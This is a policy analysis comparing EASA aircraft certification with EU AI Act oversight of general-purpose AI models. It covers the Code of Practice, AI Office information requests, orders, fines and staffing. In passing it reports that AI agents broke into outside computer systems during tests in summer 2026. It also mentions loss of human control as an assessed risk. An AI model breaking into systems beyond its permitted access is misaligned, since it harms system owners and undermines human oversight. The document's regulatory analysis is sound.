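An airliner has too many parts for EASA to check all the evidence itself, so the agency chooses which evidence to check. Part 21 calls this choice the level of involvement. The United Kingdom kept the EU rule after leaving the EU and replaced EASA's name with that of its own Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Under that version, CAA's *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, the authority assesses, for each group of related tests and data, how likely it is that the design fails a requirement without anyone noticing and how much that failure would matter for safety or the environment.

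The CAA's official guidance on this rule ties the likelihood to the novelty and complexity of the design and its tests, and to the past performance of the company's design organisation. A conventional part from an experienced manufacturer may get little or no attention from EASA. A new flight control system whose failure could destroy the aircraft will get a lot, even if the same manufacturer designed it.

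The manufacturer proposes a level of involvement for each group, and EASA decides. In an early response to comments on the method (*Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement*), EASA said it had not given novelty or complexity extra weight because it wanted to keep the process as simple as possible. Despite that aim, the current memorandum (EASA, 2024) is 71 pages long.

EASA has to judge the risk before it has seen most of the evidence, and it relies on the manufacturer to describe what is new. If a manufacturer presents an important change as routine, EASA may never look at the tests that would have revealed a problem. EASA can increase its involvement during the project, but only if something draws its attention.

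### Design organisation approval

EASA can leave so much to manufacturers because it also approves the companies themselves. The developer of an airliner needs a design organisation approval. To get one, it must show EASA that it has qualified staff, sound procedures and a system for checking its own designs. Within that system, the manufacturer's own compliance verification engineers check the evidence their colleagues have produced, and must not check evidence they produced themselves.

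EASA examines this system as well as the aircraft. On some projects, its specialists carry out the first audits with the manufacturer to check the method and the competence of the verification engineers, then leave the remaining audits to the manufacturer. If a new aircraft goes beyond what the company's approval covers, EASA must extend the approval before it certifies the design.

Small projects have easier routes. According to EASA, companies can in some cases use alternative procedures instead of a full approval, and any individual can apply for a certificate for a very light aircraft (generally up to 1,200 kg) by showing competence through the certification programme alone.

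An approved organisation can also classify changes to its designs as minor or major and approve the minor ones itself. The European Commission's 2019 regulation extended this privilege to certain major changes that involve little novelty. EASA can limit or withdraw these privileges if the organisation misuses them.

Manufacturers do most of the testing in aviation, as providers do in AI. The main difference is that EASA decides which companies are competent, which requirements apply, which tests count as proof and whether the result is good enough, while the AI Office makes none of these decisions before a model's release.

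### How a new model reaches the market

The first duty of a company training a model with systemic risk is to notify the Commission. *Recital 112* of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, explains that this often happens before training ends because companies allocate the computing power in advance.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. If the provider contests the classification and the Commission rejects its arguments, the stricter duties apply. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Neither the article nor any other part of the AI Act requires the provider to wait for the Commission's answer before releasing the model.

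The provider also has to evaluate the model for systemic risks. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that the provider must do this in particular before first placing the model on the market, and may use its own testers or outside ones. But the AI Act doesn't require the provider to send the results to the AI Office before release. The provider has to keep technical documentation and give it to the Office on request.

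The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets out the steps in detail. Providers may show compliance in other ways, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Those that sign the Code commit to the procedure in its safety and security chapter, which the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

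The provider first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks across its models. For each risk, the provider normally defines tiers of measurable capability and the protections needed at each tier. At least one tier must be above what the model can currently do. The provider must also estimate when it will develop a model that reaches the next tier.

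Before release, the provider carries out a full risk assessment. It must always cover four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks that the model might pose. Its testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that they can measure capabilities that safeguards would normally hide. They must also try to get around the safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

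The provider also has to involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If they aren't, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced them and repeated the assessment. The Code therefore sets a condition for release, but the provider writes the criteria and applies them itself.

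Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a model report, which describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risks. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

| When | What a provider that signed the Code must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or learning that the model will meet it | Notify the Commission (a duty under the AI Act itself) |
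| Within four weeks of that notification, and at least two weeks before release | Complete the framework and approve it internally |
| Within five business days of approving the framework | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Before release | Complete the full risk assessment and decide whether the risks are acceptable |
| By the day of release | Give the AI Office the model report |
| Up to 15 business days later, if the Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith | Send the full report, having already sent an interim one |
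| At least every six months | Update the report for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| At least every 12 months | Review the framework |

These deadlines leave the AI Office little time to read anything before release. A new framework can arrive about a week ahead, and an interim report can arrive on the day of release, with the full version following three weeks later. The interim report must explain why the provider decided to proceed, so the Office at least gets the central argument. If the Office refuses the extra time, the provider must submit the full report by the day of release, but still doesn't need the Office's permission to proceed.

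After release, the provider must monitor how people use the model and report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The provider must also give independent researchers free access to the model for testing, and it may not retaliate against those who follow its rules on disclosing weaknesses.

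CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing at the time. That counts in the Code's favour, but CSET was comparing it with voluntary practice. Unlike aviation certification, the Code's process does not end with a decision by an outside body.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the permit to fly either. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. No European authority had to approve the tests during which AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026.

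### What each regulator knows on the day of first use

By the time a new airliner carries its first passengers, EASA has usually been working with the manufacturer for several years. It knows the exact design, because the manufacturer has to keep track of every late change. It wrote the certification basis, agreed to the tests and watched some of them, and it has a list of the remaining problems. EASA knows less about the areas where it chose a low level of involvement. For those, it relies on the manufacturer's declaration and on its own earlier approval of the company.

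The AI Office may also know a good deal about a model on the day it is released, if the company signed the Code. The company's report gives the results of all evaluations relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. EU authorities get no comparable information about a new toy or washing machine before it goes on sale.

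However, all this information comes from the provider or from evaluators it selected. The evaluators must be financially independent of the provider, but the AI Office doesn't choose them or approve their methods. The Office doesn't have to run its own tests of the model, and it may see the results for the first time that day. The criteria can also differ between providers, so two providers could reach opposite decisions from similar results without either breaking the Code.

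If the provider hasn't signed the Code, the AI Office may know only what was in the notification. It can demand more, but it must decide what to ask for and wait for the answer while the model is in use.

### When the product changes

Aircraft designs change throughout their lives, and Part 21 classifies each change as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on matters such as the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or handling. All other changes are major. An approved design organisation can deal with minor changes itself, while EASA approves most major ones after a process similar to the original certification. Under the guidance in EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, companies without a full approval also need EASA to approve their decisions on whether a change is minor or major.

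A major change can be a large project. The A321XLR is legally a modified version of an existing Airbus design, yet EASA approved it in July 2024, about five years after its launch in June 2019. A manufacturer generally has to meet the latest requirements for the parts that a significant change affects, but it can meet older requirements for the rest. This saves a lot of work on proven parts. It can also keep an old design in production for decades, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, a modification of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

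AI models change much more often than aircraft designs. A provider can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power for each answer, and any of these may make it more capable. Under the Code, the provider must update its model report if such a change seriously weakens its reasons for considering the model safe. If the provider made the change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the changed version. It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, so the Office may receive the report after users have the new version.

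The Code also lets a provider forgo outside evaluators for a particular risk if the new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an earlier one. To qualify, it must meet three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable capability tests, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known change in the new model's behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

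This resembles the way an aircraft manufacturer reuses old evidence for unchanged parts. But it is easier to show that a modification leaves a wing unchanged than that retraining leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Retraining can affect abilities that the provider wasn't trying to alter, and tests will reveal this only if they cover those abilities.

Both systems let companies decide whether many of their own changes are important. An aircraft manufacturer can do so because EASA has examined its organisation and given it that privilege, which EASA can withdraw. An AI provider doesn't need permission to make these decisions, and if it wrongly treats an update as unimportant, the AI Office has to discover the mistake afterwards.

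The rules for high-risk AI systems are stricter. A system needs a new conformity assessment if its provider makes a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

### The Commission's new role before release

The AI Office acts only after release, with one exception. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the Commission responsible for assessing certain AI systems before they reach the market. The amended Article 75 contains this rule, and Recital 35 explains its purpose.

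A system has to meet three conditions. It must be high-risk, the AI Act must require a third party to assess it, and it must belong to one of the two categories that the AI Office supervises. Those categories are systems from the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, and systems in very large online platforms or search engines.

Very few systems will meet all three conditions. Among the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment and education, only biometric systems can need assessment by a third party, called a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features, or infer their emotions. Even their providers can often assess their own systems if they fully apply official technical standards. Otherwise, or if no suitable standards exist, they need a notified body.

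AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, may also need a third-party assessment. But Article 75 leaves product-related systems with national authorities when the AI Office's only link to them is that the same company or group made both the model and the system. This exclusion doesn't cover systems in very large platforms and search engines, so a product-related system there could in theory come under the AI Office too, though it is hard to think of a realistic example.

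A more plausible case would be a company that uses its own general-purpose model to build software that detects callers' emotions from their voices. If the company didn't apply the relevant standards in full, it would have to request an assessment from the Commission before selling the software in the EU.

No such assessment will be compulsory before December 2027 for biometric systems, or before August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the requirements don't apply until then. Systems already on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without an assessment unless their design changes significantly, and providers can sell more units of the same model.

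The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which will act on its behalf, and it can immediately withdraw the task from one that performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. This arrangement makes the Commission responsible for the result without requiring it to build its own laboratory. Because the AI Office won't do the testing itself, it will gain less technical experience from these cases than EASA gains from certifying aircraft.

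Providers of these few systems won't be able to sell them until they pass the assessment. The notified body checks each finished system against the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, human oversight and data quality. It doesn't certify the underlying model or assess whether that model could help with a cyberattack or escape human control. If the emotion-detection software failed its assessment, the company could still offer the model inside it to other developers.

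## Investigations, orders and fines

The Commission can make providers of AI models hand over information, change their products or pay fines for breaking the rules, and the AI Office does the investigative work. EASA can demand information and order changes itself, but it has to ask the Commission to impose a fine.

### Getting information about models

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it has to keep under the Act, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must reply, and it remains responsible for mistakes even if its lawyers reply on its behalf. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request for information the panel needs for its own work.

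Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can test a general-purpose AI model if the provider's documents and answers are insufficient to assess compliance, or if the Office is investigating EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk.

The AI Act mentions access through software interfaces and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, also lets the European Commission demand a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have.

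The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, the provider could learn the questions and train its next model to pass the tests.

When the Commission appoints outside experts to do the testing, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert. A strict ban would probably rule out many of the best testers, since AI companies are the main customers for this work.

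The AI Office usually tries informal contact before it uses these powers. The European Commission says in its published answers on enforcement that the Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since 2025, and according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office still prefers to start with them. The firm also notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Office can't yet enforce the rules on every model in use.

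### The first formal requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Some accounts give 29 August, which is too late, because Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post she wrote the following weekend, which is quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

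The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission hasn't named the companies. Virkkunen confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, and said others received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen reports that most requests went to companies without such contact, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. Uuk reported that by late November the Commission was questioning both about safety incidents.

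Some of the questions concerned safety and security. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical protection of their buildings;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Other questions concerned copyright. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published very little or nothing. The Commission therefore wrote to developers that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions. Euractiv links the figure of more than 30 companies to the copyright questions, so fewer may have had to answer the security questions. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler.

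The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one can expect a second request, and then a fine if it ignores that too. Article 91 doesn't require the second request, so the Commission appears to have chosen to start gently. The requests come before any formal investigation and don't mean the Commission suspects every recipient of an infringement.

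### Ordering changes to a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and, for providers outside the EU, the appointment of a representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restrict the availability of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

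Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that refuses can face a fine, so in practice these are orders.

Article 93's list omits Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider has documented its model properly but skipped the risk assessment, the Commission therefore has no express power to order the assessment. It can fine the provider, restrict the model, or evaluate the model itself and then order safeguards. Oddly, restricting the model requires no prior evaluation. The text requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", though EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately.

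A provider can sometimes avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk from its model. If the model poses systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitment.

The implementing regulation also allows interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission makes a prima facie finding of infringement, it can stop a provider from making a model available while the investigation continues. This wording seems broad enough to cover a model that isn't on the market yet, so the Commission might be able to block a release in an emergency, even though providers don't normally need its approval.

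The legal basis for this power is open to challenge. The AI Act doesn't mention interim measures for models. It only lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A provider could argue that a new power to block models goes beyond "arrangements" and should have come from Parliament and the Council. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out when the Commission may use that power.

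Orders also work less well on models that people have downloaded. The provider can stop offering such a model but can't delete existing copies, whereas it can switch off a model that runs on its own computers for European users.

### Fining a model provider

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it for breaking the rules on models, failing to answer a request or giving a misleading answer, disobeying an order under Article 93, or refusing access for an evaluation. It must consider any promises the provider made under Article 93 or in the Code of Practice.

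Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a response before it acts. In a case that may end in a fine, the implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and limits the answer to 50 pages.

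The provider can also see the evidence, but much of the file is open only to its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts because it may contain other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

The Commission can impose a large fine on a provider that withholds access to its model, but it can't charge a penalty for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to calculate the amount, but it only gives the Commission the power to impose fines.

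### Wider powers over AI systems

The AI Office has more powers over the AI systems it supervises than over models. These are systems from the same company or group as their underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

Article 75a in the text of the Digital Omnibus on AI that the European Union published in July 2026 gives the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority. The Office can start an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can ask a company for information by "simple request", which the company may decline to answer, or require the information by formal decision. It can also order the company to keep data and documents. The general market surveillance law allows it to buy products under a cover identity.

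The Office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU. Its officials can copy data, question staff and seal rooms or records. If the company resists, the national authority must help, using the police if needed. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. This power is less useful against companies that keep most of their engineers and records in the US, though the Office can also inspect remotely.

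After opening an investigation, the Office can accept a company's commitments under Article 75b and make them binding. Otherwise, it sends preliminary findings and can then adopt a non-compliance decision under Article 75c. The decision can order the company to fix the problem by a deadline and can include a fine. The Office can also add daily penalties until the company complies and charge it for the cost of the investigation. Article 75d covers the company's access to the file and the publication of decisions.

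Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal for a company to offer a chatbot that lets users create nude images of real people without their consent if the company has no reasonable safeguards. If the company built the chatbot on its own model, the Office could inspect its European offices, order it to add safeguards, fine it and charge a daily penalty until it complied. If the same company had failed to test whether its model could help with large cyberattacks, the Office could not inspect its offices or charge a daily penalty.

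| Power | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Get access to the product | Yes, including model weights | Yes |
| Inspect business premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Order a company to preserve data | No express power | Yes |
| Order a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes | Yes |
| Make commitments binding | Only to reduce systemic risk | For any AI Act duty |
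| Charge daily penalties | No | Yes |

This is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because the AI Act addresses large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control mainly through its rules on models. It probably arose because the Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote the powers over systems in 2026 but left those over models largely as the legislature had agreed them in 2024.

An inspection of a chatbot company might also uncover evidence about the model inside the chatbot. Article 75a lets the Office use information from such an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also contains the rules on models. However, the Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of each inspection, so it could not openly use a chatbot case to search for evidence about a model.

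### Using the Digital Services Act

The Commission can also act against some AI companies under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society and pay for an independent audit every year. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

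Because ChatGPT is designated as a very large online search engine, the Commission can regulate OpenAI under the DSA as well as the AI Act. It can use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act for the model, Articles 75 to 75d for the chatbot, and the DSA for the search service. If ChatGPT gave users false information about an election, for example, the Commission could ask under the DSA whether OpenAI had assessed and reduced that risk. The same department, DG CONNECT, enforces both laws.

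According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the assessment of AI in very large platforms and search engines starts with the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act (DSA). Officials enforcing the DSA can ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

Under the same preamble, the Commission may use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a makes part of this limit binding for information about AI systems. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar rule for models, so a model provider would have to rely on the preamble and on general principles of EU law.

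In practice, the restriction may only slow the Commission down. In *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection for a different purpose, but could open a new inquiry to check information it had come across during the inspection. If the same reasoning applies here, an official who reads something worrying in a DSA audit could request the same information under the AI Act.

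The Commission must also avoid punishing a company twice for the same conduct. When it sets a fine under one law, it has to take into account any final penalty for that conduct under the other.

### EASA's control over certificates

EASA compels companies mainly through its power to refuse a certificate. It can also require companies that already hold its certificates to provide documents and explanations, and it can enter their premises and copy their records.

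If a certificate holder stops meeting the requirements, EASA can respond in several ways:

- **Limitation** narrows what the certificate allows. A design organisation might lose the right to approve its own changes, for example.
- **Suspension** stops the certificate from having effect until the holder has corrected the problem.
- **Revocation** ends it.

When EASA's inspectors find a serious safety failure in a design organisation, the agency must act at once to stop or limit the work concerned. It normally gives the organisation up to three months to correct a lesser problem, and can extend that period if the organisation has an acceptable plan.

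When an aircraft in service turns out to have a dangerous design fault, EASA normally issues an airworthiness directive and leaves the type certificate in place. Revoking the type certificate is an extreme step. Each aircraft's own certificate of airworthiness depends on it, so revocation would harm airlines that had done nothing wrong.

### Airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive is a technical order that EASA issues itself, without a vote in the Commission, Parliament or Council. EASA must issue one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft and the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. The order is unrelated to an EU directive, which is a law that Member States must put into national law.

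The directive identifies the aircraft concerned, describes the danger, and sets out what owners must do and by when. If inspectors find cracks in a wing bracket, for example, EASA might require airlines to check the bracket within 50 flights and replace it if it is cracked. EASA usually publishes a draft for comment first, but can skip this step if the danger is urgent.

The EU's rules on keeping aircraft airworthy make airworthiness directives binding. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying with the directive, unless an authority grants an exemption. The owner or operator of each aircraft is responsible for compliance, while the manufacturer must propose the correction and provide instructions for it.

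An airworthiness directive isn't a punishment, and EASA can issue one without showing that anyone broke a rule. A manufacturer that did everything correctly can still have its aircraft grounded because of an unforeseeable fault. But to block an AI model through interim measures, the Commission needs at least an initial finding that the provider broke the law. Article 93 has no such condition, so it is the closer equivalent to an airworthiness directive, although an order under it binds only the provider, while an airworthiness directive binds everyone who operates the aircraft.

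### Fines in aviation

Under Article 84 of the Basic Regulation, the Commission may fine companies and individuals that hold an EASA certificate or have made a declaration to the agency. It can do so only at EASA's request and only if the infringement was intentional or negligent.

The Commission can fine an offender up to 4% of its annual income or turnover. If the infringement continues, the Commission can also impose a periodic penalty of up to 2.5% of average daily income or turnover. It has to consider how far the infringement endangered safety or the environment, and how much the offender can afford.

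Under Article 84, the Commission may impose these fines only if the other measures in aviation law, such as limiting a certificate, would be inadequate or disproportionate. National authorities impose their own penalties on the airlines, pilots and workshops they oversee.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, another EU agency, can fine credit rating agencies directly, under detailed rules that set the amounts. The legislature could therefore have given EASA a similar power. Because EASA can't impose fines itself, the engineers who work with a manufacturer don't decide how much it should pay.

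### An illustration: a company with €50 billion in turnover

The table shows the highest possible fines for an imaginary company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion in the previous year, assuming all of that turnover counts under each law. The AI Act's percentages for AI systems come from Steptoe.

| Infringement | Ceiling | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | 3% | €1.5 billion |
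| AI Act: prohibited AI practices | 7% | €3.5 billion |
| AI Act: other duties for AI systems | 3% | €1.5 billion |
| AI Act: misleading information about an AI system | 1% | €500 million |
| Basic Regulation: aviation rules | 4% | €2 billion |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | €3 billion |

The maximum fine for a misleading answer about a model can be three times the maximum for one about an AI system, because Article 101 sets a single ceiling for all infringements.

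The company's average daily turnover is about €137 million. Under the Basic Regulation, a periodic penalty could reach about €3.4 million a day. For AI systems, the ceiling is 5%, which would be about €6.8 million a day if the awkwardly worded Article 75c refers to average daily turnover.

These are upper limits, and actual fines are often much lower, like the Commission's €120 million fine against X under the Digital Services Act.

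### Fines compared with withheld certificates

A withheld certificate can cost a manufacturer more than a fine. Suppose the company in the illustration expects a new airliner to bring in €10 billion a year. If EASA withholds the type certificate for three months, it delays €2.5 billion of revenue, whereas the maximum fine is €2 billion. The company will eventually get most of that money, but in the meantime it has to pay its workers and store the finished aircraft, and airlines may demand compensation.

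A manufacturer also has a strong reason to answer EASA's questions quickly because it needs a certificate, while an AI company may already be earning money from its model when the AI Office sends it questions.

A fine under Article 101 comes after an investigation, perhaps years after the model's release. By then, the company may have replaced the model several times. If the company's maximum fine is €1.5 billion and its managers think there is a one-in-five chance of receiving it, the expected cost is €300 million, which might be less than the profit from releasing a few months earlier.

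Fines punish past conduct better than refusing a certificate does. If a manufacturer hides test results but later corrects the design, EASA can't refuse the certificate just to punish the company. A fine can still punish the deception.

The Commission's strongest threat against a model provider is an order to restrict the model. If a company earned €10 billion a year from a model in the EU and faced a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, a three-month restriction would cost it more than the fine, at €2.5 billion in revenue. The company could lose much of that revenue permanently, because customers can switch to another AI model in days, while airlines often wait years for aircraft.

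However, such an order also hurts the model's users, so the Commission has more reason to hesitate than EASA does when it delays an airliner that nobody depends on yet.

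## Expertise, staff and money

A regulator needs people who understand the products it regulates. It can employ them, or borrow them from other authorities, universities or private firms, usually for one task at a time. It can also rely on the regulated company's own specialists and check some of their work.

Suppose an AI company reports that its new model can't help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A regulator that relies on the company reads the report and asks questions. One that borrows a virologist for a month can repeat the tests. One that has employed a virologist for five years can also compare the report with those of rival companies, and may notice that a difficult test is missing.

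Employed specialists remember earlier cases and can start on a new one the same day, but they need salaries even in quiet years, and their knowledge can go out of date. Borrowed specialists cover rare subjects and bring recent experience, but they take much of what they learn with them when they leave. A company's own engineers know the product best, but they also have the strongest interest in its success.

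Both regulators get expertise from their own staff, outside experts and the companies they regulate. EASA has several hundred technical staff and pays national authorities to help. The AI Office has a few dozen technical staff, so it depends more on outside experts and the companies.

### How EASA built its expertise

European aviation authorities pooled their knowledge long before EASA existed. In 1970, several of them began writing common design codes for large aeroplanes and engines, because companies from different countries were starting to build aircraft together, as in the Airbus consortium. The group became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which later extended its codes to maintenance, flight operations and pilot licences.

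The JAA had no legal powers of its own. When a manufacturer developed a new airliner, the national authorities lent engineers to a joint team, which examined the design and recommended approval. Each country then issued its own type certificate.

EASA took over design certification in September 2003 with a full set of technical codes and very few engineers. It turned the JAA's codes into its first certification specifications, so JAR-25, the code for large aeroplanes, became CS-25. It paid the national authorities to do much of the technical work. Their engineers continued to examine designs, while EASA took legal responsibility for the certificates. EASA gradually hired its own specialists, and the JAA closed in 2009.

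This gradual start was possible because French, German, British and other authorities had been certifying aircraft for decades. The AI Office had no such authorities to rely on, since no EU country had ever approved general-purpose AI models. The nearest equivalent was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body outside the EU that tests advanced models. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, March 2025) reported that the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations.

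### EASA's staff

EASA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) lists 830 authorised positions: 700 for temporary agents, 106 for contract staff and 24 for experts on loan from national authorities. Despite their name, temporary agents at EU agencies can have indefinite contracts. About 86% of the temporary-agent posts are in the graduate-level category, which includes engineers and lawyers.

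At the end of 2024, EASA had filled 783 of its 813 authorised positions, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024* (2025). The report also shows how staff spent their time that year. It converts recorded working hours into full-time equivalents, counting 1,600 hours as one person's work for a year.

| Activity in 2024 | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Certifying products | 252 |
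| Approving and overseeing organisations | 122 |
| Writing rules | 56 |
| Checking how Member States apply the rules | 45 |
| Analysing safety data | 43 |
| Work that supports all activities | 170 |
| Everything else, including international projects | 95 |

EASA spent about a third of its working time on product certification. This includes work on new aircraft, changes to existing designs and faults that appear in service, for everything from balloons to airliners.

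### Who pays for EASA

Companies pay EASA when they apply for a certificate or approval, and also pay for continued oversight. For 2026, EASA expects the following new income:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and charges | €171.3 million | 77% |
| EU subsidy | €45.2 million | 20% |
| Contributions from non-EU countries | €3.1 million | 1% |
| Other income | €1.9 million | 1% |

The budget also includes €37.6 million left over from earlier years, which brings the total to €259.1 million. The EU subsidy mainly supports work that has no paying customer, such as writing rules and inspecting national authorities.

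EASA charges fees for certification, so when more manufacturers apply, it receives more money to examine their designs. However, Parliament and the Council authorise the number of posts through the EU budget, including posts that industry pays for, so the agency can't add posts simply because it can afford them. They authorised 15 more temporary agents for 2026 than for 2025.

The Basic Regulation requires fees to cover the full cost of the services, but product certification lost money in 2024:

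| 2024, € million | Product certification | Organisation approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| EASA's own staff | 57.6 | 30.5 |
| Payments to national authorities and other outside bodies | 6.2 | 16.0 |
| Other costs | 21.3 | 11.4 |
| Result | −16.9 | +13.2 |

The surplus on approvals covered most of the loss on certification, and EASA took the rest from its reserve. *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*, by the regional airline association ERA, reports that in response, a study group set up by EASA's Management Board recommended changing the fees so that income covers all costs. The group also suggested that EASA seek a share of the charges airlines pay for using airspace, to support its work on air traffic management. EASA's estimate of fee income for 2026 is 22% higher than its estimate for 2025.

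Relying on fees could compromise EASA's independence, but it also protects the agency's technical work from cuts in public spending. If Parliament and the Council halved the EU subsidy, EASA would have to reduce its rule-writing and inspections, but manufacturers' fees would still fund certification.

### The work EASA gives to others

EASA still relies on outside expertise more than 20 years after it was founded. It outsources work to national aviation authorities and to "qualified entities", which are accredited bodies that can carry out certification or oversight tasks under an authority's responsibility. EASA's *Management Board Decision 07-2026* (2026) puts this year's outsourcing budget at €26 million, across 3,500 contracts.

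EASA pays for these contracts by time and materials, so it knows the final cost only at the end of the year. In June 2026, the Management Board set aside another €3.5 million from accumulated fees. Airfares were rising, and EASA had received more applications than expected in some fields, such as flight simulator approval.

EASA prefers to keep product certification in-house. In its 2024 accounts, payments to outside bodies made up about 7% of the cost of product certification, compared with 28% for organisation approvals. Visiting a maintenance firm in Asia or checking a flight simulator follows a fairly standard procedure, and a national inspector can do it well. Deciding whether an unusual wing design meets the requirements takes more specialised knowledge, and the answer may affect how EASA treats the next manufacturer with a similar idea.

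### How many people work at the AI Office

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Hiring took longer than planned. A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* put the number at more than 100. By about September 2025, the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

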